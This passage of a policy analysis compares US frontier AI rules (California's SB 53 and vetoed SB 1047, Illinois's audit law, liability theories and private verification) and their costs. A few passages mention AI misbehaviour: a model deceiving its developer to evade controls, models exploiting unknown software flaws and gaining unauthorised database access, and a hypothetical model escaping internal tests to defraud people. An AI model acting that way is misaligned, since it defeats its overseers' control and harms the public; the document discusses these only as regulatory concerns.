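Good evidence suggests that large developers already do much of what disclosure laws require. Ball says most frontier developers already write safety documents, and the California Legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made publishing frameworks an industry practice. It also found that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. SB 53 therefore probably adds the least work for the most open companies and more for those that had published little.

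In *AI Model Facts*, Matt Perault of a16z argues that disclosure mandates in general make a document more expensive to produce, because a company that can be penalized for errors or omissions has to pay people to check for them. A large company can give the job to its lawyers and policy staff. A start-up may not even have a general counsel, so its engineers and founders do the work instead of building the product. Perault concludes that disclosure rules can help the biggest companies by burdening their smaller rivals.

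His firm invests in such start-ups, but arithmetic supports him on the relative burden. Rinehart's highest estimate of the first-year work under New York's bill is 2,810 hours, or about $560,000 at an assumed $200 an hour. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend 11 percent of it on compliance, which could decide whether the company survives. A company just above California's $500 million revenue threshold would spend about 0.1 percent.

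The start-up would almost certainly have no obligations under SB 53 unless it used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. Even then, with revenue under $500 million, it would only have to publish basic facts, report critical incidents, avoid false statements and respect whistleblowers. A start-up that adapts someone else's large model also seems to be exempt, because the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. Ball's $1 billion spending threshold even more clearly exempts small companies from his safety disclosures. His model specification requirement could still apply to a small company whose chatbot became very popular, so Perault's objection is stronger there.

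Federal proposals also tie duties to developer size. A bipartisan House draft from 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, uses the same $500 million revenue line for its large developers, though it also requires outside audits, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The FRONTIER Act would scale its duties to the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The cost objection is therefore strong against a rule that covers every AI company but weak against the main laws and bills on severe risk.

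Thresholds that exempt small companies can also exempt important ones. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which spends huge sums but has no product, has little or no revenue. Under SB 53 it would not need a safety framework, and since it releases nothing, it would not need to publish a report either. Californians would learn almost nothing about it unless it had a critical incident. Ball's spending test would cover it, so his threshold is better for severe risk, even though revenue better indicates how easily a company can afford to comply.

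A threshold based on computing power could also miss dangerous models, because developers may find ways to train them with less. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further laws. From January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the legislature decides whether to change them. If it lowers the thresholds to cover models trained with less computing power, the rules will reach the smaller companies that Perault worries about.

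### Compelled speech

Perault also argues that many disclosure mandates violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are most willing to uphold a compelled commercial disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. A calorie count, for example, passes easily. If a law makes a company give its opinion on a disputed subject, the government needs a much stronger justification.

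Perault relies on two cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the court ruled against a California requirement that online businesses assess and report the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services. By Perault's account, the court held that the state was making companies express opinions, and that the First Amendment applies even to reports that only the government will read. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court blocked a law that made social media companies report twice a year on their content moderation policies. Perault thinks a duty to speculate about a model's future dangers would fail for the same reasons.

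Some parts of SB 53 are more exposed to legal challenge than others. A release date or a list of supported languages is plainly factual. The results of tests a developer has already run are factual too, although deciding which risks to test for involves judgement. The framework is the most vulnerable part because it requires a company to explain how it thinks about catastrophic risk, a subject on which experts disagree. In the law's defence, California doesn't tell developers what to conclude, and a description of a company's actual procedures is closer to fact than a prediction about children's welfare. If Perault reads *NetChoice* correctly, the confidentiality of the quarterly summaries of internal risks gives that requirement no special protection.

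Ball's proposed model specification requirement may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than anything in SB 53. It would make a company publish how it wants a chatbot to handle politics and other sensitive subjects, and those instructions closely resemble the content policies in *X Corp.* A federal statute would face the same problem, because the First Amendment also binds Congress. Ball considers both of his proposed duties light, but they could fare differently in court. Ranking rules by restrictiveness tends to miss the burden of compelled speech, because a rule can cost a company very little and still force it to say something it would rather not.

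Perault's alternative is a short fact sheet called AI Model Facts. It could include the model's release date, the languages it supports, the date its training data ends, the company's headquarters location, links to the terms of service, and perhaps results on well-established benchmarks. Developers would publish it with each new base model and correct it if they learned that something important had changed. Companies that only adapt another developer's model would not have to describe how that developer built it. Any further disclosure, such as a safety framework, would be voluntary, and Perault hopes companies would compete to be more open.

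Much of this resembles the basic facts in SB 53, which also include the release date, languages and general restrictions on use. Perault also asks for a training cutoff and a headquarters address, which SB 53 doesn't require, and he would apply his rule to base-model developers of any size, while California exempts everyone below 10^26 operations. His proposal therefore covers more developers than SB 53, but in much less depth. It is a sensible response to consumer ignorance because it would help a customer choose between two chatbots. It offers almost nothing against severe risk, since a hospital couldn't learn from the disclosures whether either chatbot could attack its network.

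### Evidence before stricter rules

In AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026), Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. He also values it for holding developers to their safety commitments. He wants independent audits as well, so by "starting point" he does mean that more should follow.

Disclosure is meant to solve what Ziosi and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Early rules may entrench mistakes, as ICLE warns, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks, and an agency that only waits learns mainly from accidents. Disclosure lets lawmakers learn while they postpone a decision.

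A hypothetical example shows what that is worth. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that frontier models are dangerous enough to need licensing. If they are, they will do an average of $50 billion of harm a year without it, and if they aren't, they will do none. Licensing would prevent all the harm but cost the economy $15 billion a year either way. With no further information, lawmakers should not require licensing, because it would cost more than the expected harm of $10 billion a year (20 percent of $50 billion).

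Now suppose that a disclosure law reveals after one year whether the danger is real. Lawmakers would then introduce licensing only if it was, and the expected cost from the second year on would fall to $3 billion (20 percent of $15 billion). The information saves $7 billion a year, far more than a few companies would spend on reports. This is the strongest argument for disclosure, and it holds even if disclosure doesn't make any model safer.

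This argument depends on the reports being informative. If they revealed a real danger only half the time, the expected cost would be $6.5 billion a year and the saving would drop to $3.5 billion. If every developer reported that its models were safe regardless of the truth, the saving would be zero. The argument also assumes that society can tolerate the risk of harm in the first year. If the possible harm were $100 billion a year, the expected harm while lawmakers waited would be $20 billion, and they would do better to license at once and repeal the law if the evidence was reassuring. That plan needs a legislature willing to repeal a licensing law, and Ross's record of occupational licensing suggests that few legislatures are.

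SB 53 may not yield much information, because its definition of a critical safety incident excludes many warning signs. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights as unauthorised access only if it results in death or bodily injury, and the same condition applies when a developer loses control of a model. The law does cover one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls and this materially raises catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such events would probably not count if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive its developer. They also say California will need to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

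The public will also see less than the state does. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblower reports are all exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents with the names removed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Officials can pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Secrecy may encourage developers to be candid, but it will leave outside researchers relying mostly on what developers choose to put in their frameworks and system cards.

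New York and Illinois legislated without waiting for those yearly summaries, and Illinois added outside audits. Their lawmakers had other evidence, including developers' published documents and the incidents themselves. But the timing suggests that disclosure alone isn't enough to make legislators wait, which is one reason Ball would pair it with a limit on new state laws.

For the same reason, it matters how long disclosure lasts. According to the Cato Institute, most major provisions of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft, including its transparency requirements and its override of state law, would expire after three years, though Congress could renew some of them. States could then regulate again just as developers could stop reporting. Under Ball's bill, the reports would continue after the limit on state laws ended, so legislators would have current evidence when deciding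 what to do next.

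## Where liability belongs in the order

Ball's limit on new state laws would still let people sue AI developers under general law. Many free-market analysts treat this existing liability as the baseline for measuring other rules. They rank it below disclosure because it adds no new burden on developers, while even a mild disclosure rule adds some. They usually rank new statutory liability above disclosure.

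Existing liability can be expensive even as a baseline. Free-market analysts disagree sharply about how much it could cost AI developers, and in 2025 Ball changed his mind about whether it was tolerable.

### Negligence, strict liability and statutory duties

Suppose again that a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network, and a patient is hurt because doctors cannot open her records. If she sues the developer for negligence, she must prove that it failed to take reasonable care, as a reasonable person in its position would have, and that this failure led to her injury. She might show that the developer skipped a hacking test that all its rivals run. If the developer took reasonable care, it owes her nothing, however badly she was hurt.

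Under strict liability, the developer's care is irrelevant, and the person harmed only has to prove that the model caused the harm. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Ball's February 2025 essay in Hyperdimensional, gives the example of a neighbour's dog that slips through a fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays even if the fence was excellent. American courts extended strict liability to manufactured products in the middle of the 20th century. In a later correction, Ball noted that since 1998 an influential guide for judges has treated design defects more like negligence, by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness. A model's hacking ability is presumably part of its design, so a claim labelled "strict product liability" might still depend on whether the developer could reasonably have built the model differently.

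A legislature can also write a duty of care into a statute and decide who may enforce it, what the penalty is, and whether someone must be harmed before it can be enforced. The duty may be worded just like negligence, but if the state can sue before any harm occurs, it works partly as an ex ante rule.

Existing law can apply to AI without a special theory. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey argue that courts can handle "black-box" systems, whose inner workings nobody fully understands, because the usual tests concern the defendant's conduct or the product's design. A judge can decide whether a developer tested its model properly without knowing why the model produced a particular answer.

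### What lawsuits reveal

Lyons would rely on lawsuits to show which designs injure people. Industry standards would develop from those lawsuits, and practitioners would revise them as new cases came in. He admits that this process is slower and messier than licensing, but he expects it to adapt better to new technology and to be less likely to result in fixed rules that protect established companies from newcomers.

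A lawsuit against OpenAI supports him, because the plaintiffs identified a danger that lawmakers and experts had largely overlooked. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Ball discussed the complaint that month in *For All Issues So Triable* and saw sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with whatever the user seems to want, as one of the main issues. He pointed out that neither the European Union's AI Act nor SB 53 mentioned it, and that researchers had better methods for measuring bioweapon risk than for deciding how a chatbot should respond to a troubled teenager.

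The same complaint shows that liability under existing law can go well beyond damages. According to Ball, the parents asked the court to order age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. An order granting all of this would restrict OpenAI more than SB 53 does, and would require no new AI statute.

Lyons's process also depends on cases reaching a public result. The R Street Institute, Thierer's employer, has published a much bleaker account, in which companies settle weak claims to avoid years of legal expense and bad publicity. The few claims that survive provide "fragmentary, delayed signals" about technology that has since changed. The defendant may learn something from a confidential settlement, but the rest of the industry learns very little. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, adds that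 judges and juries without technical expertise set the standard of care, and only after someone has been hurt.

The lessons from lawsuits may also concern the wrong companies. Ryan, Baptista and Lee (2026) find in *AI Litigation Roundup* that the first AI suits targeted developers, but that current suits increasingly target organisations that use AI tools. Such cases could do more to help a hospital use an AI system safely than to help a developer decide whether to release one.

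### Ball's change of mind

In February 2025 Ball called the mid-century expansion of liability a failure. The reformers had hoped that manufacturers would compete to make safer products, but he thought they had created a kind of casino, in which a few plaintiffs win huge sums and most injured people get nothing. His main example was the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper with cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical unlikely to cause cancer. The award was reduced to $21 million on appeal.

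A week later, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he warned that judges could extend the same system to AI without a legislative vote. He therefore considered leaving the law alone the riskiest choice for developers. He found it plausible to compromise by accepting a central regulator, perhaps like the FDA, in return for firm limits on liability. One of the best-known free-market writers on AI could at that point imagine preferring a regulator to existing law, which most of his colleagues regard as the lightest option.

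*Where We Are Headed Part II* argues that developers should not have to pay when customers misuse their models, just as power companies don't pay for what people do with electricity. It would still hold developers responsible for their own misconduct. For example, if a model escaped during a company's internal tests and began defrauding people, the company should pay.

In the essay, Ball also imagined a lawyer using a developer's published safety framework to prove that the developer knew about a risk before it released the model. A disclosure rule could therefore make existing liability more expensive even if it left negligence law unchanged. But the same document could also help a developer show that it had been careful, so the rule could raise or lower its legal costs.

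His tone changed after the Raine complaint, which he described as the tort system "working as designed". The complaint alleged a real injury and tied it closely to the developer's product, unlike the cases he had criticised earlier. He didn't withdraw those criticisms, and still thought unchecked litigation could crush the American AI industry. He wanted Congress or the states to write a framework that would guide judges without shielding developers, along with technical standards for the care that companies owe children and people in distress.

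By October, when he published his federal bill, he was describing a "change of heart". He wrote in Hyperdimensional that existing law would probably work well for the next few years, and perhaps much longer, but might eventually need profound changes for the industry to stay healthy.

He also argued in a November essay for Big Think that judges can loosen liability as well as tighten it, while regulators mostly tighten. In the 19th century, for example, courts in northern states made farmers build the fences that kept livestock off railway tracks, although most precedent would have put that duty on the railways. He admitted that cases take years, that the law differs between states, and that nobody knows how much liability AI developers face.

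Ball's view of liability for catastrophes hardly changed. In February he wrote that liability gives companies only a weak reason to guard against extreme harms, and in November he explained that a company facing such a harm would probably go bankrupt whatever it did. His new confidence in the common law therefore applies mainly to injuries like the one alleged in *Raine*. For severe risks, his bill relies more on the safety framework.

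### Shavell's four factors

Economists studied this weakness long before AI. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on four factors.

Where liability belongs in the order depends partly on who knows more about the risk. If a company understands its activity better than officials do, the prospect of paying damages encourages it to use that knowledge, while a regulator might require the wrong precaution. Frontier developers build the models and run most of the tests, so this factor favours liability. The case is weaker if disclosure gives officials the same information, or if the developer hasn't tested for the danger either.

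Liability's place in the order depends partly on whether a developer could pay for all the harm it might cause. A developer can afford damages for one death, but probably not for an epidemic or the collapse of a power grid. It loses nothing more once damages exceed its assets, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes. A regulator can require precautions in advance, while the developer still has the money to pay for them.

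Liability also works poorly if injured people are unlikely to sue. A patient may never learn that an AI model helped the hackers, let alone which one, because a gang could use several models and keep no records. Adam Raine's parents, by contrast, had transcripts of his conversations with a named product.

The remaining factor is administrative cost. Courts spend money only when someone sues, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including those that never harm anyone. This strongly favors liability in an industry with a million small firms. Frontier AI has only a handful of large developers, so supervising them would cost little compared with a major disaster, and litigation over a complex model could itself be very expensive.

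Shavell concludes that liability is suited to ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment need substantial direct regulation. AI belongs in both groups, since harm to one chatbot user resembles an ordinary accident, while the risk that a model helps someone release a pathogen is closer to the hazards of a chemical plant. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell adds that it is generally better to use liability and regulation together, because neither achieves the right level of safety alone when regulators lack information and some injurers escape suit or cannot pay.

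### A precaution that doesn't pay

An example shows how much the ability to pay can matter. Suppose a model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $200 billion of harm. Its developer is worth $40 billion, including the value of its business, and would lose all of it in damages. For $60 million a year, the developer could adopt a precaution that halves that chance.

The expected harm is $200 million a year (0.1 percent of $200 billion). The precaution would cut it to $100 million, so society would save $100 million in expected harm for $60 million. But the developer can't pay more than $40 billion, so under strict liability the same $60 million would reduce its expected payments by only $20 million, from $40 million to $20 million. A developer that cared only about money would not take the precaution.

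A company would have to be worth at least $120 billion before the precaution paid for itself. Alphabet is worth far more than that, but a start-up with a powerful model might be worth far less. Insurance could help cover the difference, although *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats catastrophes as a separate problem from the AI losses that brokers expect existing policies to cover.

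A low chance of being sued reduces the saving further. If victims could trace the disaster to the developer only half the time, the saving would fall to $10 million. Even a developer that could pay the full $200 billion would then save only $50 million, so it would decline too.

Negligence gives the developer a somewhat stronger incentive in this example. The precaution costs less than the harm it prevents, so a court might well decide that reasonable care required it. A developer that adopted it would then owe nothing if disaster struck anyway, and would save the full $40 million in expected payments instead of $20 million. That is still less than the precaution costs, but a developer worth $60 billion would save enough to cover it. The advantage disappears if the victims cannot prove what reasonable care required, which is likely when the technology is new.

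Managers may adopt the precaution anyway, because they don't want to hurt people or have the public despise them. The calculation shows only that damages would not give them enough reason to. A lower place in the free-market ranking can also leave the public less protected, since liability restricts the developer least when the developer has the least to lose.

### What SB 1047 contained

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed on September 29, 2024, tried to deal with some of these problems by combining a duty of care with duties that began before training. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) contained much more than liability provisions, though public debate often treated it as a liability bill.

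It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of over $100 million, and some expensive modified versions. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a loosely supervised model, as well as comparably grave harms.

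| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Set up security protections, a safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | Large developers keep a published safety framework |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed, with a public report by the day of release |
| Safety methods | Reasonable care, as a court would judge it | The developer's choice, which large developers must then follow |
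| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Other remedies for the state | Court orders, damages and punitive damages | None under the act's penalty clause |

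SB 1047 required a developer to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It did not impose strict liability, as Ball acknowledged even while he opposed it. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts could consider four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of its safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

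Only the Attorney General could sue a developer for breaking the safety rules. Injured people got no new right to sue, but kept any rights they had under existing law. The fines in the table applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For a model that used $500 million of computing, the first fine could reach $50 million, which is 50 times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

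Some clauses addressed Shavell's factors almost directly. Developers had to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it, which would have made successful lawsuits more likely. If related companies had structured themselves to escape liability unreasonably, a court could make them pay jointly. The Attorney General could also seek a court order before anyone was hurt. A 0.1 percent annual chance of disaster is hardly an imminent threat, so the developer in the example would probably not have been fined for skipping the $60 million precaution. But a court could have ordered it to adopt the precaution while it was still solvent.

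The same features explain why critics ranked SB 1047 far above disclosure. The bill did not require developers to get permission to release a model, so it was not a licensing law, but nearly all its other burdens were heavier than those of SB 53. It required developers to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable", with little established practice to guide them, and a court could later disagree. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual compliance statement that assessed how much harm the model might do. The bill also required companies renting out large amounts of computing power to check their customers' identities, and it created a Board of Frontier Models to approve changes to its thresholds.

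Ball's own objection was mainly about timing. In *How I Approach AI Policy*, he writes that in 2024 he expected models to pose new biological and cyber risks soon, but wasn't confident enough about their timing or form to support a law that would be hard to undo. He had promised to reconsider if models became better at reasoning through problems and catching their own mistakes. He concluded from OpenAI's o1 model that they had, and he later supported SB 53.

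He also complains that SB 1047 would have fixed computing-power thresholds that soon became outdated. That criticism is weaker, because the bill required a state agency to update the thresholds every year from 2027, and SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations. However, SB 53 dropped the duty of care. The legislature still declared in *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would partly depend on developers taking due care, but it left that duty to existing law.

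### The case for stronger liability

Law professor Gabriel Weil would make liability the main instrument of AI policy, though he thinks existing law is too weak for that role. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he disputes the view of Ramakrishnan and two co-authors that liability should mostly fill gaps until government introduces proper regulation. He argues that the central problem is that developers can impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly.

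Weil would start with strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, activities that courts call "abnormally dangerous" because they can seriously hurt others even when the people doing them are careful. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes has a reason to look for precautions that no judge would think to require. Under this rule, victims also don't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which may be impossible for a new kind of model.

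Strict liability alone doesn't solve the problem of the $40 billion developer. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) describes Weil's framework, which also requires insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities. For risks that nobody can insure, he would use punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. These would charge the developer for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals the danger, since nobody could collect the money after the catastrophe.

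In the earlier example, the developer cannot pay for $160 billion of the $200 billion disaster, so $160 million of expected harm each year falls on others. Suppose the same weakness in the model also has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 million accident, and the precaution halves that chance too. If a court added $16 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the expected charge would be $160 million a year, equal to the expected harm that now falls on others. The $60 million precaution would then save the developer about $100 million, as much as it saves society.

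Current law would be unlikely to allow such an award. Weil says in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that current law requires victims to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation would rarely be constitutional. The award in the example is 160 times the compensation.

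Free-market analysts can also object that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. If jurors put the annual chance at 0.01 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the right award would be $1.6 billion. At 1 percent it would be $160 billion, and an accident that did $100 million in damage would bankrupt the company. Ball noted in early 2025 that good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk barely existed, and Lyons uses similar uncertainty to argue against government vetting. Under Weil's framework, officials don't have to predict the risk before release, but courts do have to estimate it after an accident, when jurors have just seen something go wrong.

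Open models, which anyone can download and run, raise a different problem because their developers cannot recall the copies. SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for copies under the developer's control but extended the duty of reasonable care to copies that other people held. In August 2025, Ball asked what courts would do if the facts of *Raine* recurred with a model running on someone's own computer, but he did not answer the question.

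Strict liability could discourage open releases even when they do much more good than harm. Suppose an open model is worth $1 billion a year to its users but earns its developer only $50 million, and would cause $100 million of expected harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the developer would not release the model because it would lose money. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for general-purpose models partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. Under negligence, a careful developer could release the model, but bystanders would bear the $100 million of harm.

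## Standards and outside verification

Under negligence law, a developer's liability depends on what counts as reasonable care. Hardly anyone has written this down for frontier AI, but a standard could define it. Free-market analysts usually place standards between disclosure and licensing, though the term covers rules that vary widely in strictness.

NIST's risk framework is voluntary. SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to follow the safety frameworks they write and publish. Government could go further by imposing what Ogus called a performance standard, which sets the result a model must achieve, or a specification standard, which prescribes the method.

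The voluntary framework is less burdensome than any disclosure rule, but a prescribed method can be more burdensome than approval based on test results. So Thierer and Chilson's favorable view of voluntary standards doesn't mean they would accept a binding one.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A voluntary standard can become more restrictive even if its text stays the same, because plaintiffs in negligence cases can cite it as evidence of what careful companies do. Following common practice helps a defendant but doesn't guarantee a win. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although carrying radios was not yet general practice.

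Government can also make a standard a condition of doing business with it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend putting audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defence. They would also have government contracts require frontier companies to carry explicit insurance for AI risks, which would let insurers add their own conditions. A developer that sells nothing to government could ignore these requirements, but few large developers would want to.

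Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, lets a state agency designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for the act's own rules. The federal text must cover incident reporting, catastrophic risk and outside audits about as strictly as the act does. A developer that tells the agency it will comply this way breaks Illinois law if it then fails to meet the federal text, even if that text was issued as guidance. A separate Illinois bill would treat developers as meeting some of its own requirements if they agreed to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act.

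### Ball's private governance proposal

In April 2025, six months before he published his disclosure bill, Ball proposed having private bodies do much of the work of setting and checking standards. He was then a fellow at both Fathom and the Mercatus Center. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) calls for a statute under which the government would authorise private organisations to oversee frontier developers, and would supervise those organisations. The government could authorise as many as it saw fit, and each developer could choose whether to join one. The organisation would check whether its members met a heightened standard of care and certify those that did.

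In return, the developer would get protection from tort claims over customers' misuse of its models. If a gang used a certified developer's model to attack a hospital, an injured patient might be able to sue only the gang. The protection would not cover claims under civil rights or consumer protection law. Since it concerns misuse by customers, it presumably wouldn't cover harm the developer itself caused.

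Ball doubts that a central regulator could adapt fast enough. He estimates that AI algorithms become around 400 percent more efficient each year, so a dangerous ability that only a few companies can afford now could be one that many people can afford a year later. He would rather set up a process for finding good rules than write the rules into law, so he wants several bodies to try different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. These bodies could also pass safety information between rival developers, who might break antitrust law if they shared it directly.

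Competition between private bodies could easily reward the most lenient one. Suppose the liability protection is worth $50 million a year to a developer, and meeting the standard costs $30 million a year with a strict body and $5 million with a lax one. The developer gains $20 million a year by joining the strict body and $45 million by joining the lax one.

Ball says his proposal guards against such a race to the bottom, and government supervision of the private bodies is central to it. If officials withdraw a lax body's authorisation and its clients then lose their protection, developers have a reason to avoid that body. In the example, a 50 percent chance of losing the protection would cut the expected gain from the lax body to $20 million, the same as from the strict one. Supervisors would therefore have to catch lax bodies more than half the time, which would be hard for an agency that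 Ball expects to lag behind the technology.

The scheme is voluntary in law, but the more liability the courts impose on developers, the harder it would be for them to go without a certificate. A developer that expects to pay $3 million a year in misuse claims would join neither body, while one that expects to pay $500 million could hardly afford to stay out. Ball's October 2025 bill dropped the idea of trading certification for protection from liability and left existing liability in place.

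### Licensed verifiers

Fathom promotes a scheme similar to Ball's, built around independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which government sets safety standards in terms of outcomes, and licensed groups of experts compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Developers opt in to gain a trusted signal and a clearer legal position. Ball would let the private bodies compete partly on their technical standards, while Fathom would have government decide what counts as safe enough. Fathom's approach leaves verifiers less room to compete by lowering standards, but it assumes that officials can define the outcomes.

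A sceptic could object that a system of licensed verifiers amounts to licensing. For the verifiers it does, since they need an official's permission to do the work. Ross's complaints about licensed occupations apply to them too. If licences are hard to get, a few established firms will do all the verifying and charge high prices.

Whether outside verification amounts to a licence depends on what a developer can do without a certificate. Under Fathom's opt-in model, the developer can release its model anyway and face ordinary liability, much as an accountant can work without the title of certified public accountant. If a law requires the developer to hire a verifier but lets it release the model whatever the verifier concludes, the law imposes an audit requirement. The developer needs a licence in substance only if it cannot release the model without the verifier's approval, and it would then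 matter little to the developer that the verifier was a private company.

A shortage of verifiers could make required verification work much like licensing. If the law requires verification and only two organisations are licensed to provide it, a developer that both turn away cannot comply, however safe its model is. Whoever controls the supply of verifiers then has some control over developers, even though no law requires them to get permission to release a model.

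### Illinois's annual audits

Illinois has gone further than any other state on outside verification. The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. Advocates also sought audit requirements in California and New York, but neither state's final law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

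Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. From January 1, 2028, every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. The extra year gives the small field of AI auditors time to grow. The act uses SB 53's definition of a large developer, and a company that later meets that definition has 90 days to comply.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays for the audit. It can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor needs demonstrated competence, including experience working with frontier AI safety experts. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer can still hire someone else next year. At $5 million an audit, a firm that hopes to keep a client for five years has $25 million at stake when it decides how critical to be. Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract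 terms to stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements on safety frameworks, release reports, summaries of risk from internal use, and truthful statements. The act also requires a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor checks that too. The auditor may see all material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. For security, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking.

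The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. It must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer keeps the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The state can request the report, but that copy is also subject to redactions for trade secrets and security, so officials may learn little more than the public does.

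A developer that has broken its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for each later violation. A bad audit report is not an offence in itself, but the audit a developer pays for may provide evidence of a violation. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties. Only the Attorney General can sue.

By the measures of restrictiveness used earlier, the audit adds cost but no delay, because it is annual and a developer doesn't have to wait for the auditor before releasing a model. The assumed $5 million fee would be 1 percent of revenue for a company just above the threshold, and roughly nine times Rinehart's highest estimate of the cost of paperwork under New York's bill.

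Another part of SB 315 is stricter in legal form. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it files a statement of its ownership and contacts and pays its share of the cost of administering the act. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, which a frontier developer might earn in a few seconds. Friedman would have called this requirement registration, because the act lists no grounds on which officials could refuse a complete statement.

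### What an auditor measures against

Accountants audit a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but AI auditors have far less to check against. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as checking developers' safety and security claims and evaluating their systems and practices against "relevant standards". They would have auditors draw those standards from the company's own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. In Illinois, however, the main applicable regulation mostly refers back to the company's own policy.

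Suppose the developer that promised 1,000 hours of outside testing completes only 900, while the one that promised "appropriate testing" does 50. The auditor may have to report a material departure at the first company but could find that the second complied in full. Readers who compared only those conclusions would trust the wrong developer. The auditor must describe its methods, which might alert a careful reader, but the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether either framework is good enough.

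Industry best practice can't yet fill much of the gap. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, points out that evaluators have no agreed way to measure a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the risk of losing control of it. Under the proposal, a federal centre would develop the measurements later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Definitions can also take years. The critique notes that officials still hadn't settled what counts as a reportable cyber incident four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on the subject.

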